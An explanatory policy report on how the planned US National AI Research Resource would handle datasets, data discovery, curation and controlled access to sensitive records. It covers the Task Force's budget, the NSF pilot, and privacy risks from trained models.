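# Datasets, data discovery and testbeds in the plan for a US National AI Research Resource

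## The Task Force's plan and the place of data beside computing

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared infrastructure for AI research in the United States, mainly for researchers and students who lack the computers and data that large technology companies and rich universities have. A federal advisory committee, the NAIRR Task Force, planned it between June 2021 and January 2023. Much of the plan concerns computing power, but the Task Force also proposed shared datasets, a service for finding them, a way for vetted researchers to work on confidential records, and access to testbeds, which are simulated or live environments for trying out AI systems. The Task Force sent these proposals to the President and Congress in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), with a draft bill attached.

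Congress ordered the plan in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, to set up the Task Force in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The two offices appointed 12 members, in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. Congress was worried about access to data and computing power, which had become concentrated in large firms, well-funded universities and national laboratories. According to the Task Force, this concentration was drawing talent out of the rest of academia and narrowing the range of people who shape the field. Over 18 months the members held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 experts and invited written comments twice, the second time on an interim report of May 2022.

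Congress defined the NAIRR in the same law, and the NAIRR Task Force reprinted the definition in that interim report. The definition describes a system that gives researchers and students computing power "co-located with publicly-available, artificial intelligence-ready government and non-government data sets", along with educational tools and user support. It leaves "artificial intelligence-ready" undefined, so the Task Force had to work out what condition a dataset should be in.

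Congress also listed nine things that the plan had to cover, two of which bear directly on data. The Task Force had to set out the capabilities needed to provide curated (cleaned, labelled and documented) datasets. It also had to assess the barriers to using high-quality government datasets and recommend solutions. The law lists curated datasets among the capabilities for "a shared computing infrastructure", next to the user portal and the educational tools. Congress had therefore made data secondary to computing before the Task Force met.

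The NAIRR Task Force found that government data was hard for agencies to share and for researchers to obtain. Agencies were short of the money and staff needed to document and share their data. The data was often of low quality, common standards for exchanging it were missing, and statutes limited what some agencies could release. Researchers faced a different procedure at each agency, sometimes an improvised one that depended on knowing the right person. In response, the Task Force mostly recommended building on data-sharing efforts that the government had already begun. This was realistic, but it left the NAIRR dependent on how fast other offices moved.

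### Who was to run it

The Task Force wanted a non-government organisation or consortium, chosen by competition, to run the NAIRR from day to day. This Operating Entity would run the user portal, write the policies, train users and connect the parts, but it would not own most of the machines or data. Those would come from resource providers: universities, federally funded laboratories and companies that receive public money to supply computing, data, testbeds or training. A majority of the Task Force wanted the NSF as the "administrative home". The NSF would pay the Operating Entity and supervise it through a Program Management Office of 8 to 10 federal staff. Above both, a Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction and choose the resource providers.

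Congress would fund the Operating Entity through the NSF and the resource providers through whichever agencies sponsored them. The NAIRR Task Force accepted this complication because it feared that a single funding agency would steer the NAIRR towards its own mission and leave other agencies' researchers without support. The arrangement is awkward for data because the Operating Entity would decide which datasets met the NAIRR's criteria and run the catalogue, while most of the money for storing them would be in other agencies' budgets.

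### Keeping data next to the machines

Co-location means storing data beside the machines that will process it, so that researchers can send their programs to the data instead of downloading it first. The Task Force argued for it because AI training sets can run to many terabytes, which take many hours to move over the commercial internet.

Ten terabytes is 8 × 10¹³ bits, so transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, if nothing else uses the line. A research group can tolerate that delay, but moving a government archive can take months. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, offers 10 petabytes of public environmental data, a thousand times as much. Even at 10 gigabits per second, that archive would take about 93 days to move. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 36 petabytes of genetic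 sequencing data, which would take about 11 months at the same speed.

Few projects need a whole archive. Someone studying hailstorms in one state can download a subset, and 100 gigabytes crosses a 1-gigabit-per-second line in under 15 minutes. Co-location therefore matters most to people who train models on very large collections or use them repeatedly. It matters much less to a class of students working with a small, tidy dataset, and the Task Force wanted the NAIRR to serve them too.

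The Operating Entity was to bring data and computers together in two ways. It would invest in data stores at the supercomputing centres while those centres added computing capacity, and it would negotiate contracts with the commercial cloud companies at educational discounts. Several agencies had already moved archives to the cloud. NOAA had 10 petabytes on three commercial platforms, the NIH had its sequencing data on two, and NASA was storing newly collected earth science data in the cloud so that people could analyse it without downloading it. The NAIRR Task Force told the Operating Entity to use these archives and repeat the approach.

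Cloud storage only partly solves the problem. An archive on one company's platform is close to that company's processors, but a researcher whose computing time is at a university supercomputer still has to move the data out. The NAIRR Task Force noted in its interim report that large transfers can be expensive when commercial clouds are involved. The final plan does not specify how each archive should be made available. The Operating Entity would have to decide whether to copy the big repositories that the NIH and NASA already run well or give NAIRR users access some other way.

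Some data, especially confidential data, would stay where it was. Agencies hold confidential records under laws that restrict who may use them and for what purpose, and the Task Force wanted data providers to keep control over access. Federal statistical agencies were also setting up a common process for applications to use their restricted data, and the Task Force saw no reason to duplicate it. The catalogue would list these datasets wherever they were, and the NAIRR's planned secure zone would handle approved work on sensitive material. Datasets that researchers created on NAIRR machines would stay in NAIRR storage next to those machines. The plan therefore goes beyond the legal definition by including data that is not public, but it does not keep much of that data beside the computers, as the definition describes.

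Researchers would search for data and submit computing jobs through the same portal. Computing time and storage would use credits at rates derived from their cost, while downloading a dataset or model from a repository would use none.

### What the budget set aside for data

The Task Force estimated that the NAIRR would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion was for resource providers, $370 million for the Operating Entity and $30 million for outside evaluation. Only the Operating Entity's budget has a separate line for data.

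| Operating Entity cost | Year one | Each later year | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central portal and resource integration | $15M | $10M | $65M |
| Training and user support | $15M | $15M | $90M |
| Data integration and curation | $10M | $5M | $35M |
| Internal research and technology development | $15M | $15M | $90M |
| Other, including advisory boards and governance | $15M | $15M | $90M |
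| Total | $70M | $60M | $370M |

Data integration and curation is the smallest of the five budget lines, at about 9 percent of the Operating Entity's money and 1.3 percent of the whole budget. The Task Force had found in its interim report that labelling and annotation were hard to automate and took many hours of expert time. If one specialist costs $200,000 a year with overheads, which is a reasonable assumption, $5 million a year pays for 25 people, in a system that was eventually to serve 150,000 researchers. The Task Force expected users to do most of the curating themselves, in a shared data commons, with staff to support them. It is hard to judge whether $5 million a year would have covered even the support, since the plan has no estimate of how many datasets there would be.

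The 1.3 percent is a minimum, because data repositories could also compete to become resource providers. The Task Force listed "trusted data providers and hosts" alongside computing facilities among the kinds of provider that agencies should fund. But it did not divide the $2.25 billion between computing and data, so data's total share can't be calculated from the plan and could have been a few percent or much more.

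The few funding rules favour computing. Every two years, a $750 million funding round would support at least six awards of up to $200 million each. The NAIRR Task Force reserved the largest awards for big computing investments and wanted lower, unspecified caps for data and services. Three computing awards at the cap would use $600 million of a round, leaving $150 million for everything else, including training and testbeds.

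The Task Force also based its budget estimate mainly on computing. It began with one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021, adjusted it because demand had exceeded the supply of machine time, and concluded that the need in those years would have come to more than $1 billion. That money would have served about 19,000 users, at roughly $53 million per thousand. The Task Force then added estimates for data, software and training, but the budget tables give no separate amount for them within the $2.25 billion. The Operating Entity's budget uses a rule of thumb from advanced computing, that running a complex infrastructure for a year costs about 20 percent of what the infrastructure itself costs.

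Computing also had numerical targets. At launch, the NAIRR was to offer 48 to 60 million hours a year on machines with four graphics processors each, enough to give 50,000 people about 1,000 hours each. At full capacity, it was to offer three times as much. It was to include at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. The plan had no comparable target for data, in either storage volume or number of datasets.

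Leaving the funding split open is defensible. Agencies already pay to keep their own archives, so the NAIRR might have needed little new money to make good use of them, and a competition lets reviewers fund the best proposals whatever they are for. But a data repository would have competed at a disadvantage, because reviewers would have had targets to meet for computing and none for data. In an appendix of possible measures of success, the Task Force suggested recording how much money went to computing, data, training and testbeds, but this would have revealed an imbalance only after the agencies had made the awards. The draft bill would not have helped either, because it authorises a single sum of $440 million a year for everything.

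### The order of building, and what followed

The Task Force planned four phases. In the first year Congress would authorise and fund the NAIRR, and the government would choose the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would then hire staff, build the portal and help recruit the first resource providers. It was to open basic services within nine months of receiving its award, and no later than 21 months after the programme began. The NAIRR would be fully operational by the fourth year.

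The NAIRR Task Force's one firm data requirement for opening day was a working catalogue that gives each new dataset a digital object identifier, a reference that stays the same if the file moves. At least some data sources were also to be available. The government was to seek providers of both open and sensitive data in the first round, but the Task Force expected users to see only open data at the start. Systems for open data cost far less to run than those for sensitive data, and the legal agreements are simpler. Access to sensitive data would follow as the legal and security work allowed. The timing of the data commons is less clear. In one passage the Task Force listed it among the things to add soon after launch, and in another it expected a first version during initial operations.

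The Task Force had suggested a pilot as a stopgap, to run on existing machines and datasets until the full NAIRR was ready, and the government built that first. The NSF and partner agencies launched it in January 2024, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, or TACC (2024), reported that two of its machines were among six national supercomputers in the scheme. By the NSF's count, the pilot has since supported over 800 research projects, with more than 25 private-sector partners. In September 2025 the agency invited bids to run a permanent successor (NSF, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025), and a year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with TACC. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award for this NAIRR Operations Center at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to cover the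 portal, user support, training and the integration of computing and data. The Task Force had budgeted about $62 million a year for its Operating Entity. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the NSF pays for some related work elsewhere. It has announced $83 million in awards for data infrastructure under a separate programme, Integrated Data Systems and Services, and the new centre is to connect users to what that programme produces.

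Congress has done less than the Task Force asked. Its draft bill would have required the NSF to establish the NAIRR within 12 months and authorised $440 million a year for it through fiscal year 2028. Members of both chambers introduced a bill with the same purpose, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and supporters in the House reintroduced it that March. The NSF announced the operations centre as its own investment, not as something established under such an act.

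## How datasets were to be found, documented and curated

The NAIRR hoped to offer research data, but the NAIRR Task Force found in its interim report that such data was often scattered across many institutions, hard to discover and too poorly documented to reuse. The data came in very different forms, such as video, sensor readings and free text, and many datasets had few or no labels. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "tumour" on a scan, that a model learns to predict.

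The Task Force also wanted data to be dense, meaning that it contains enough examples of whatever a researcher is studying. If one in 10,000 scans shows a disease, a dataset of a million scans gives a model only 100 cases to learn from. The Task Force warned that researchers without good data would be unable to compete at the leading edge and might build biased, inaccurate or insecure systems.

Labelling data was slow, and it was harder because some fields had no agreed standards and researchers in others followed them inconsistently. Combining datasets adds more work, since two hospitals may record the same blood test under different names and in different units. Somebody also has to maintain each dataset, move it when necessary and eventually retire it. The Task Force concluded that the NAIRR could not curate that much data itself, so it left most of the work to users.

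### The search and discovery service

The Operating Entity was to run a search service for government and non-government datasets anywhere in the country. The service would include a public index that people could read without an account. Each entry would list metadata, notes on known problems, code that users had contributed, and the dataset's deprecation status (whether its maintainers had withdrawn or replaced it). A researcher could then learn about a batch of wrong labels before spending weeks on the data.

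The most ambitious part was a record of how people had used each dataset, which the NAIRR Task Force wanted the service to show. It also wanted figures on use to guide the choice of new data. Its interim report had suggested that users acknowledge the NAIRR in standard wording and cite a particular publication about it, so that software could find their papers. That would identify research done with the NAIRR, though not necessarily the dataset behind it. The draft bill came closer to identifying the data, with a public list of projects, updated at least every three months, that described each project's data, questions and methods.

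Such a list would have been more useful than a count of downloads, which doesn't show whether the data went into a published analysis or an abandoned homework exercise. Even good usage figures are a risky guide to what to acquire, because people use the data they can find. Well-known datasets attract more users, so a rare dataset on a little-studied crop disease, for example, looks unwanted.

The federal government already had a data search website, data.gov, which points to material from agencies and the projects they fund. The Task Force judged it insufficient because most of what a visitor could retrieve was web pages or text, and numerical scientific datasets were "deeply buried". It was also limited by its focus on federal data, since the NAIRR was to list data from other sources too. The Task Force still wanted the NAIRR to work with data.gov. The Operating Entity could encourage agencies,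 states and cities to contribute datasets that met the NAIRR's criteria, and it would design its own service to fit a planned federal data catalogue.

The draft bill is weaker on this point because it would have required a comprehensive catalogue of open testbeds but not of datasets. For data, it offered a general portal and a public summary of the categories of resources available.

### Tiers and the "analysis-ready" label

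The Operating Entity was to sort datasets into tiers, each with its own acceptance criteria. The Task Force suggested grading metadata, provenance (where the data came from and what people have done to it since), information about past use, and the availability of a persistent identifier. It did not set the number of tiers or the thresholds between them. Datasets in every tier would need substantive documentation.

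The Operating Entity also had to define "analysis-ready" and mark the datasets that qualified. The Task Force gave a detailed example of what the definition might require. The data would be in a structured format, such as a relational table, JSON (a text format for nested records) or Neo4j (a database of linked items). It would come with:

- its semantics, meaning what the values stand for
- its provenance
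- an account of the process that generated it
- a data dictionary, which defines each field
- related code
- summary statistics for checking quality, such as ranges and counts of missing values
- information about how earlier analyses used it

Datasets would have to use their field's standard vocabulary where one exists, such as gene ontology codes in biology or the standard objects of mapping software in geography. But the Task Force wanted the catalogue to include rare or important data even if it was incomplete, so that other people could finish preparing it.

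The list suits tables better than the images and recordings on which many AI models depend, although a table can index those. It also includes earlier uses of the data, so the creators of a new dataset would presumably have to analyse it themselves before it could qualify for the label.

A more serious gap is that a dataset could satisfy every item on the list and still be unsuitable for training a model. The list does not cover how dense the data is or whether it represents the people or places a model will be used on. The notes on known problems might fill that gap, but only after somebody had noticed and reported the problem.

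The Task Force's instructions to the Operating Entity on dataset standards seem to conflict. The Operating Entity was to publish a list of acceptable formats and specify what "analysis-ready" means, but it was not to define dataset standards, because these were changing fast and the people who use the data were better placed to write them.

The conflict is small for formats. The Operating Entity could list the formats its tools can read and borrow from existing work by groups such as the Research Data Alliance, an international body that develops ways to share data. The label is harder to reconcile with the instruction. Once a national catalogue sorts data by the label, researchers who want others to use their data will document it to meet the label's definition, which will then be a standard in practice. In a field without an agreed vocabulary, the Operating Entity would also have nothing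 to borrow.

The Task Force was probably right to ask for a definition anyway. *AI-Ready Data Pilot Project Report* (Sheridan, Schneider and Klein, 2025), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that practitioners judged by intuition whether data was ready for AI, asking how quickly they could get from the raw data to a working machine learning pipeline. The answer depends on who is asking and what they are building. The report proposed replacing this intuitive test with explicit data requirements, metadata standards and validation tests. Setting these is roughly the job that the Task Force left to the Operating Entity.

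The draft bill went further than the plan on standards. The plan called for "interoperability guidelines" for repositories, so that their data and software could work together. The bill would have required "interoperability standards" and criteria for accepting datasets, and it would have required repositories to be chosen and developed through competitive bidding.

### A commercial marketplace or a public commons

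Researchers needed a shared place to curate data, and the Task Force considered two models. Companies already ran AI marketplaces where users shared and documented data, code and models. Users assessed the contributions, and the company enforced the community's standards. The Operating Entity could contract with one or more of these companies, or build an AI data commons with similar features and its own terms of use and review system.

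The NAIRR Task Force thought the commons "likely to be preferable" for a federally funded resource, but gave little reason beyond the federal funding. A stronger reason is that a company that enforces the rules may also be able to change them, raise its prices or close the service, and researchers could then lose access to work they had done for the public. A marketplace already has software, staff and users, whereas a new commons starts empty and gives people little reason to visit. The Task Force's interim report had partly addressed this problem by proposing to start with a core of high-value datasets.

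Contributors would receive public recognition, preferential access to NAIRR resources, or both. The interim report also suggested a leaderboard of top contributors and an exchange in which companies would share data through the NAIRR and learn from researchers' analyses of it. This would give companies a reason to clean and label their data before sharing it.

Extra computing time is likely to be the most persuasive of these rewards, but it could work against the NAIRR's aim of widening access. A large laboratory can earn it by assigning a student to curation for a month, but that usually isn't possible for a lecturer with a heavy teaching load at a small college, the kind of user Congress wanted the NAIRR to serve. The Task Force wanted substantial staff support for contributors, which would have helped, but curation was the smallest item in the Operating Entity's budget.

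Because both models had merit, the Task Force left the choice to the Operating Entity, which was to test the curation services and evaluate them within the first five years of operation. The draft bill would have settled the choice in advance, since it listed a data commons among the resources that the NAIRR must offer and mentioned neither a marketplace nor a trial.

### Faulty and retired datasets

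Some datasets have faults that better documentation can't fix. A dataset may include personal records that its creators had no right to share, or its labels may reflect the prejudices of the people who wrote them. The Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to quarantine datasets with legal, ethical or discriminatory faults and to publish its controls so that outsiders could review them. The Ethics Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts and user representatives, would help design the rules. Acceptance criteria would be stricter for data likely to be used where privacy or civil rights were at risk.

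The Task Force also wanted an archive of retired datasets, which researchers could use to study different kinds of bias and to test how robust models are to faulty data. This is a good idea, because a withdrawn dataset may be the best evidence of why a model trained on it went wrong. An archive can keep a collection of photographs that underrepresents dark-skinned people, with a warning attached, but it may have no right to keep photographs that the law requires it to delete. The plan does not distinguish the two cases. The draft bill provides for an ethics review and for retiring resources that are no longer available or needed, but not for an archive.

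### An illustration: one dataset from submission to retirement

In a hypothetical case, a civil engineer has 40,000 photographs of concrete bridge decks, and an expert has marked the cracks in 6,000 of them. She submits the collection with a spreadsheet whose columns have no descriptions. The Operating Entity's staff check the file formats and ethics questions, assign a persistent identifier and list the dataset in a low tier. The public entry includes a warning that most of the photographs have no labels.

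Two other research groups want to train a crack detector, so they label 14,000 more photographs through the commons. At five minutes each, this takes nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 weeks of full-time work for one person. One group also writes the missing data dictionary and contributes its code, and receives extra computing time in return. The staff then review the dataset and mark it as analysis-ready. Within two years, the dataset's entry lists a dozen projects that have used it.

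One of those projects finds that almost all the bridges are in warm, dry counties, and that models trained on the photographs miss the damage that road salt causes. The staff list this among the dataset's known problems and leave the dataset available, since a warning is enough. Later a contractor shows that it owns 3,000 of the photographs and never agreed to their release. The staff quarantine the dataset until the engineer has removed those photographs and submitted a new version.

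When a better national survey appears, the staff mark the engineer's dataset as deprecated and move it to the archive. A team studying regional bias uses it there, without the contractor's photographs. The plan does not specify who would have authority to impose or lift the quarantine, or whether the staff would have to warn people who had already downloaded the disputed files.

### What exists now

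The pilot began with datasets from federal agencies. FedScoop reported contributions from NASA and NOAA at the pilot's launch, and JD Supra reported that the US patent office would supply structured patent and trademark records. NSF (2025) then sought datasets for teaching AI skills and planned to point users to them through the pilot's portal. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* required anyone proposing a dataset to answer 15 questions in six categories.

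In August 2025 NSF and its partner agencies chose ten datasets, including sonar surveys of shipwrecks, images of marine life, simulations of turbulence, and data on software supply chains. One dataset, which UCSF helped produce, combines more than 3,500 microbiome samples from about 1,300 pregnant women. Researchers can get it from the March of Dimes' repository, so the pilot helps them find the data but does not store it.

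These datasets supply a small part of the curated collection in the plan, with an emphasis on education. The NAIRR Pilot also has a search tool, the *Community Catalog*. There is less evidence of use. According to Bruch, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, but that figure covers all resources, including computing and models, so it doesn't measure how often people used a particular dataset.

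NSF's larger investment is in the systems that connect data. When it launched Integrated Data Systems and Services in 2025, NSF said it had no other programme dedicated to running data systems on a national scale. Of the $83 million it awarded in July 2026, $49 million went to two projects. One is the National Data Platform, whose software the pilot's catalogue already uses. *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $24.5 million expansion with a portal and a catalogue of ready-to-use data and AI services. Manish Parashar, who co-chaired the Task Force, is one of the project's leaders.

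The other large project, Fabric for AI-Driven Science, also has $24.5 million over five years. It will link repositories to computing resources, including the NAIRR, according to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation’s future data backbone* (2026). Together, the two projects should supply much of the search service and the links between repositories that the Task Force wanted. NSF expects to make nine more awards, worth $60 million, under the programme, according to its *Integrated Data Systems & Services*.

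NSF has a dedicated programme for curation, *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2026), which offers $60 million to $100 million to improve existing scientific datasets but not to collect new ones. Most of the money will go to awards of up to $2 million or $5 million, lasting up to three years. Teams may use AI to extract features, write metadata and combine datasets, which is some of the work the Task Force found expensive in 2022. They may also build tools that assess the readiness of many old datasets at once. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

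NSF will pay selected teams to curate datasets, whereas the Task Force planned to rely mainly on recognition and computing time. Payment is a more dependable incentive for tedious work, but only the selected teams receive it, and it ends with the award. NSF asks applicants how they will maintain their datasets and how other researchers will be able to contribute. Those contributions to individual datasets would serve part of the commons' purpose.

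Research communities have also developed their own documentation formats. The best known in machine learning is Croissant, which MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released in 2024. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and gives a machine-readable description of its contents, files, record structure and the meaning of its fields. Large repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle support the format. Croissant therefore covers the data dictionary and some other items on the Task Force's analysis-ready list. But a correctly completed file does not guarantee that the labels are right, and it can't be used to measure how many people use the dataset.

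Usage records remain the least developed part of the search service. NSF is funding an exploratory project that infers how useful cybersecurity datasets are from their documented use in scientific papers. The aim is to help funders decide where to invest. The project could be a model for other fields, but it falls far short of recording the use of every dataset in a national catalogue.

Nothing equivalent to the plan's shared tiers, common definition of "analysis-ready", central quarantine or archive appears to exist yet. NSF requires each team in its dataset programme to address access, integrity and retirement, so the rules may differ between datasets. A researcher who wants to study withdrawn data would have to search for it project by project.

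## Controlled access to sensitive data

Some of the most useful data for AI research describes identifiable people, such as hospital patients and taxpayers. In May 2022, the NAIRR Task Force was still undecided about confidential data and discussed arrangements for it only "if the decision is made" to include it. By January 2023, it had concluded that a successful NAIRR would need both open and sensitive data, with the sensitive data added after launch.

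### Two zones

The NAIRR Task Force wanted at least two access zones. NAIRR-Open would serve open science and teaching, where ease of use matters most. NAIRR-Secure would serve people working with data protected by law or contract, such as health records and confidential agency files.

Within a zone, every computer, network and data store would follow the same security and access rules. A hospital offering records to NAIRR-Secure would then have one set of controls to assess, whichever machine the researchers used. The rules would differ between zones because health privacy law requires controls on hospital records that would keep out a class of students who need accounts by next week.

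Uniform rules also have a drawback, since mildly sensitive data has to meet the same requirements as the most sensitive data in its zone. The Task Force allowed for more tiers to be added later. Its interim report had described a range of access levels, from a "green zone" open to all users up to secure enclaves.

An enclave is a closed computing environment where people can analyse data but can't freely copy it out. NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more enclaves with common security controls, and a specialised resource provider would run them, monitor security and check that each project complied. The enclaves would have to be able to meet the requirements of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and the rules for Controlled Unclassified Information, which is government material that is sensitive but not secret. The provider would also have to obtain the Authorization to Operate that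 some data owners demand, which is a formal decision by an official to accept a system's security risks.

The two institutions would also sign a data use agreement. The NAIRR Task Force says these agreements usually cover publication, intellectual property, ownership of derived datasets and disposal of the data. In its interim report, it found them slow to negotiate because universities had too few negotiators, data providers had little to gain from granting access, and the parties struggled to agree on indemnification, or who pays if something goes wrong. It suggested a standard process. The final plan recommends basing the agreements on the Five Safes, but its list of usual terms omits trained models, which may be the main thing a researcher wants to take away.

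The Task Force cited two NIH programmes as working examples of keeping data and computers together. All of Us collects health and genetic data from volunteers across the country, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative gathered patient records from many health systems. In both, researchers analyse individual records inside a cloud environment. All of Us approves a person, who can then start projects without a separate review of each one, while the COVID programme required a request for each project. The All of Us method is faster, but the COVID programme's method fits the Five Safes better. The Task Force wanted to link both programmes to the NAIRR and did not discuss this difference.

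### The Five Safes in one project

British statisticians developed the Five Safes, which treats projects, people, settings, data and outputs as separate sources of risk. In a hypothetical example, two researchers at a state university want to predict which children with asthma will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They ask for 60,000 patient records from 40 hospitals.

Under "safe projects", reviewers ask whether the research is lawful, is worthwhile and needs these particular records. They approve the plan to improve follow-up care but refuse a second aim of giving insurers a risk score for each family. Under "safe people", the researchers sign security agreements and take training, and the provider monitors their use of the system. A graduate student who joins six months later must also sign an agreement and take the training before logging in.

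For "safe settings", the researchers connect to the enclave remotely and can't download files or copy text to their own computers. For "safe data", the provider removes names and replaces dates of birth with ages and hospital names with regions. This lowers the risk of identifying someone but doesn't remove it, because a nine-year-old with a rare second illness may still be recognisable in a small region.

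Finally, under "safe outputs", staff check whatever the researchers want to take out. The enclave in this example forbids tables that report on fewer than ten children. One table shows that 14 children in a region returned to hospital. Another, which leaves out children with cystic fibrosis, shows 13. Each table meets this rule on its own, but subtracting the second from the first reveals that one child with cystic fibrosis returned. A trained checker knows to look for this. The researchers also want to take out their prediction model, which is much harder to check.

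### When the output is a trained model

A trained model can reveal the records it was trained on, even if none of its millions of numbers looks like a patient record. Some models store records outright. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by comparing each new case with the training examples, so anyone who exports the model also exports the data. Neural networks don't store examples in this way, but they can memorise them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early language model, including people's names and contact details. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document.

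An attacker can also infer whether someone's record was in the training data without recovering the record itself. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so someone who already knows a patient's details can enter them and see whether the model is unusually confident. Shokri and colleagues (2017) showed that this technique, called membership inference, worked on models trained on hospital discharge data. In the asthma project, it would reveal that a child had been in hospital with asthma, and if a model were trained only on HIV patients, it would reveal that a person had HIV.

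In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force warned of "model-inversion attacks", which try to extract sensitive training data from a model. The corresponding passage of the final report omits this warning. The final report requires technical and contractual controls on exports, along with evaluation and monitoring, but it does not explain how to evaluate a model.

The final plan relies on enclaves and human review, and its main text names no technique for limiting what a model reveals. The security and privacy chapters of the interim report don't name one either. They come closest in a passage about high-risk datasets with "embedded privacy protections", which affected communities would have to review, but the final plan dropped that review. The lack of a named technique is surprising because the government's 2021 request for comments, quoted in ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NSF on a National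 AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2021), had promised "secure, privacy-preserving frameworks". The Task Force had also heard from Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, a group that builds privacy-preserving software.

The best-known technique is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training so that no one person's record affects the model much. In its simplest form, a training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible models:

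P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a child's record was in the data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent when ε is 1. Researchers often set ε to 8 for image models because smaller values reduce accuracy too much, and the limit is then 99.97 percent. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, but the mathematical guarantee at that setting is weak.

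With federated learning, each institution, such as a hospital, trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model, so its records never leave. This would suit data that agencies refuse to move. But the finished model can still reveal its training data, so somebody has to decide whether to release the model.

In Britain, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) found in the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* that secure environments had no mature process for checking trained models, and proposed one that starts when researchers first apply. Some of the same team produced a free software package, now called SACRO-ML. During training, it warns researchers about risky settings, such as those that let a decision tree put a single patient in a group alone. After training, staff use it to run simulated attacks, including membership inference, and read the results before deciding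 whether to release the model.

Passing these tests shows only that the attacks the staff tried did not work. Testing is still much better than reading through the model's parameters, and the Operating Entity could have adopted a similar procedure. Alternatively, staff could keep the model in the enclave and let outsiders query it. This prevents outsiders from inspecting the parameters, but membership inference can work through queries alone, so staff would have to limit who queries the model and how often.

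### The route to restricted federal statistics

Sixteen federal statistical agencies and units hold detailed records on subjects such as income, crime, health and schooling. NAIRR users were to apply for restricted data through the Standard Application Process (SAP), a common process required by the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018.

A researcher who found a restricted dataset in the NAIRR catalogue would therefore apply through the SAP portal, and the agency that held the data would decide whether to grant access. Computing time would need separate approval. A researcher could be granted 1,000 hours on a NAIRR machine and still be refused the data, or could receive the data in an agency enclave that lacked the processors to train a large model on it.

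The Task Force hoped that the National Secure Data Service (NSDS) would help. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress had ordered the NSF to set up this demonstration project to test ways of linking records across government and giving researchers access to them. Researchers often need data from more than one agency. For example, someone studying whether a training scheme raised wages needs the scheme's list of participants and another agency's earnings records.

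The Task Force also proposed a joint working group of the NAIRR and the Interagency Council on Statistical Policy, which brings together the heads of the statistical agencies. The group would assess options for a "secure node" where researchers could run large-scale AI analysis on government data for statistical purposes. It would also write access rules, in compliance with federal confidentiality law, for data that agencies did not intend to offer through the SAP or the NSDS. The node was the only proposal that would have put restricted statistics and large computers in the same place, but the Task Force asked only for an assessment of options and set no deadline or budget.

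The draft bill would have required the Steering Committee to create the working group. It would also have required the node to follow the SAP and, "as practicable", form part of the NSDS. But the bill does not mention NAIRR-Secure. It would have required minimum security rules for everyone and only allowed stricter tiers, so the NSF could have complied without opening a secure zone.

### What "for statistical purposes" allows

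The agencies collect much of this data under a promise, backed by the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, to use it only for statistical purposes. The act defines these as the "description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups", without identifying the people or organisations in them. The definition also includes developing methods that support such work, but excludes uses of identifiable data that affect a particular respondent's rights or benefits, such as deciding whether to audit someone's taxes.

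Many machine learning projects fit, such as training a model to estimate poverty in small counties, or to sort written job descriptions into standard occupations so that an agency can count them. A general AI model is different because it has no fixed purpose. If a company trained a chatbot on survey answers, its customers might use it to estimate poverty or to guess a named neighbour's income, and the agency couldn't know in advance which.

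Models that score individuals fall in between. Research on which circumstances lead to unemployment is statistical, but an employer might later use the resulting model to reject applicants. Those applicants may never have answered the survey, so the definition does not clearly forbid this, though it is hardly what respondents agreed to. The act does not mention AI training, so each agency would have to judge such uses for itself. Agencies have good reason to be cautious, since an employee or approved researcher who knowingly discloses protected data can face up to five years in prison. Separate laws further restrict the use of census answers and tax records, and research on census records generally has to benefit the Census Bureau's own work.

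The Task Force used the phrase "for statistical purposes" without discussing any of this. This was probably the most important question it left to the working group, because the answer determines whether researchers could have used the secure node to build AI models or only to do statistics faster.

### The privacy dispute

Civil-liberties groups doubted that the government should offer such data at all. In a joint submission, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two institutes that study the social effects of technology, asked the Task Force to recommend pausing the NAIRR until it had solved the privacy problems. They warned that even anonymised government data could expose people, and that differential privacy had a "significant gap between theory and practice". They also argued that access rules would do little to prevent later harm, because a company could use a model that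 academics had trained on the NAIRR for a purpose no reviewer had approved.

The claim that there were no best practices goes too far for ordinary statistics, since secure research centres for census and other records had operated for years. It was much closer to the truth for trained models, as the British work confirmed a year later. The argument about later use is harder to answer, because an enclave that protects the people in the data can't protect the people on whom the model is later used.

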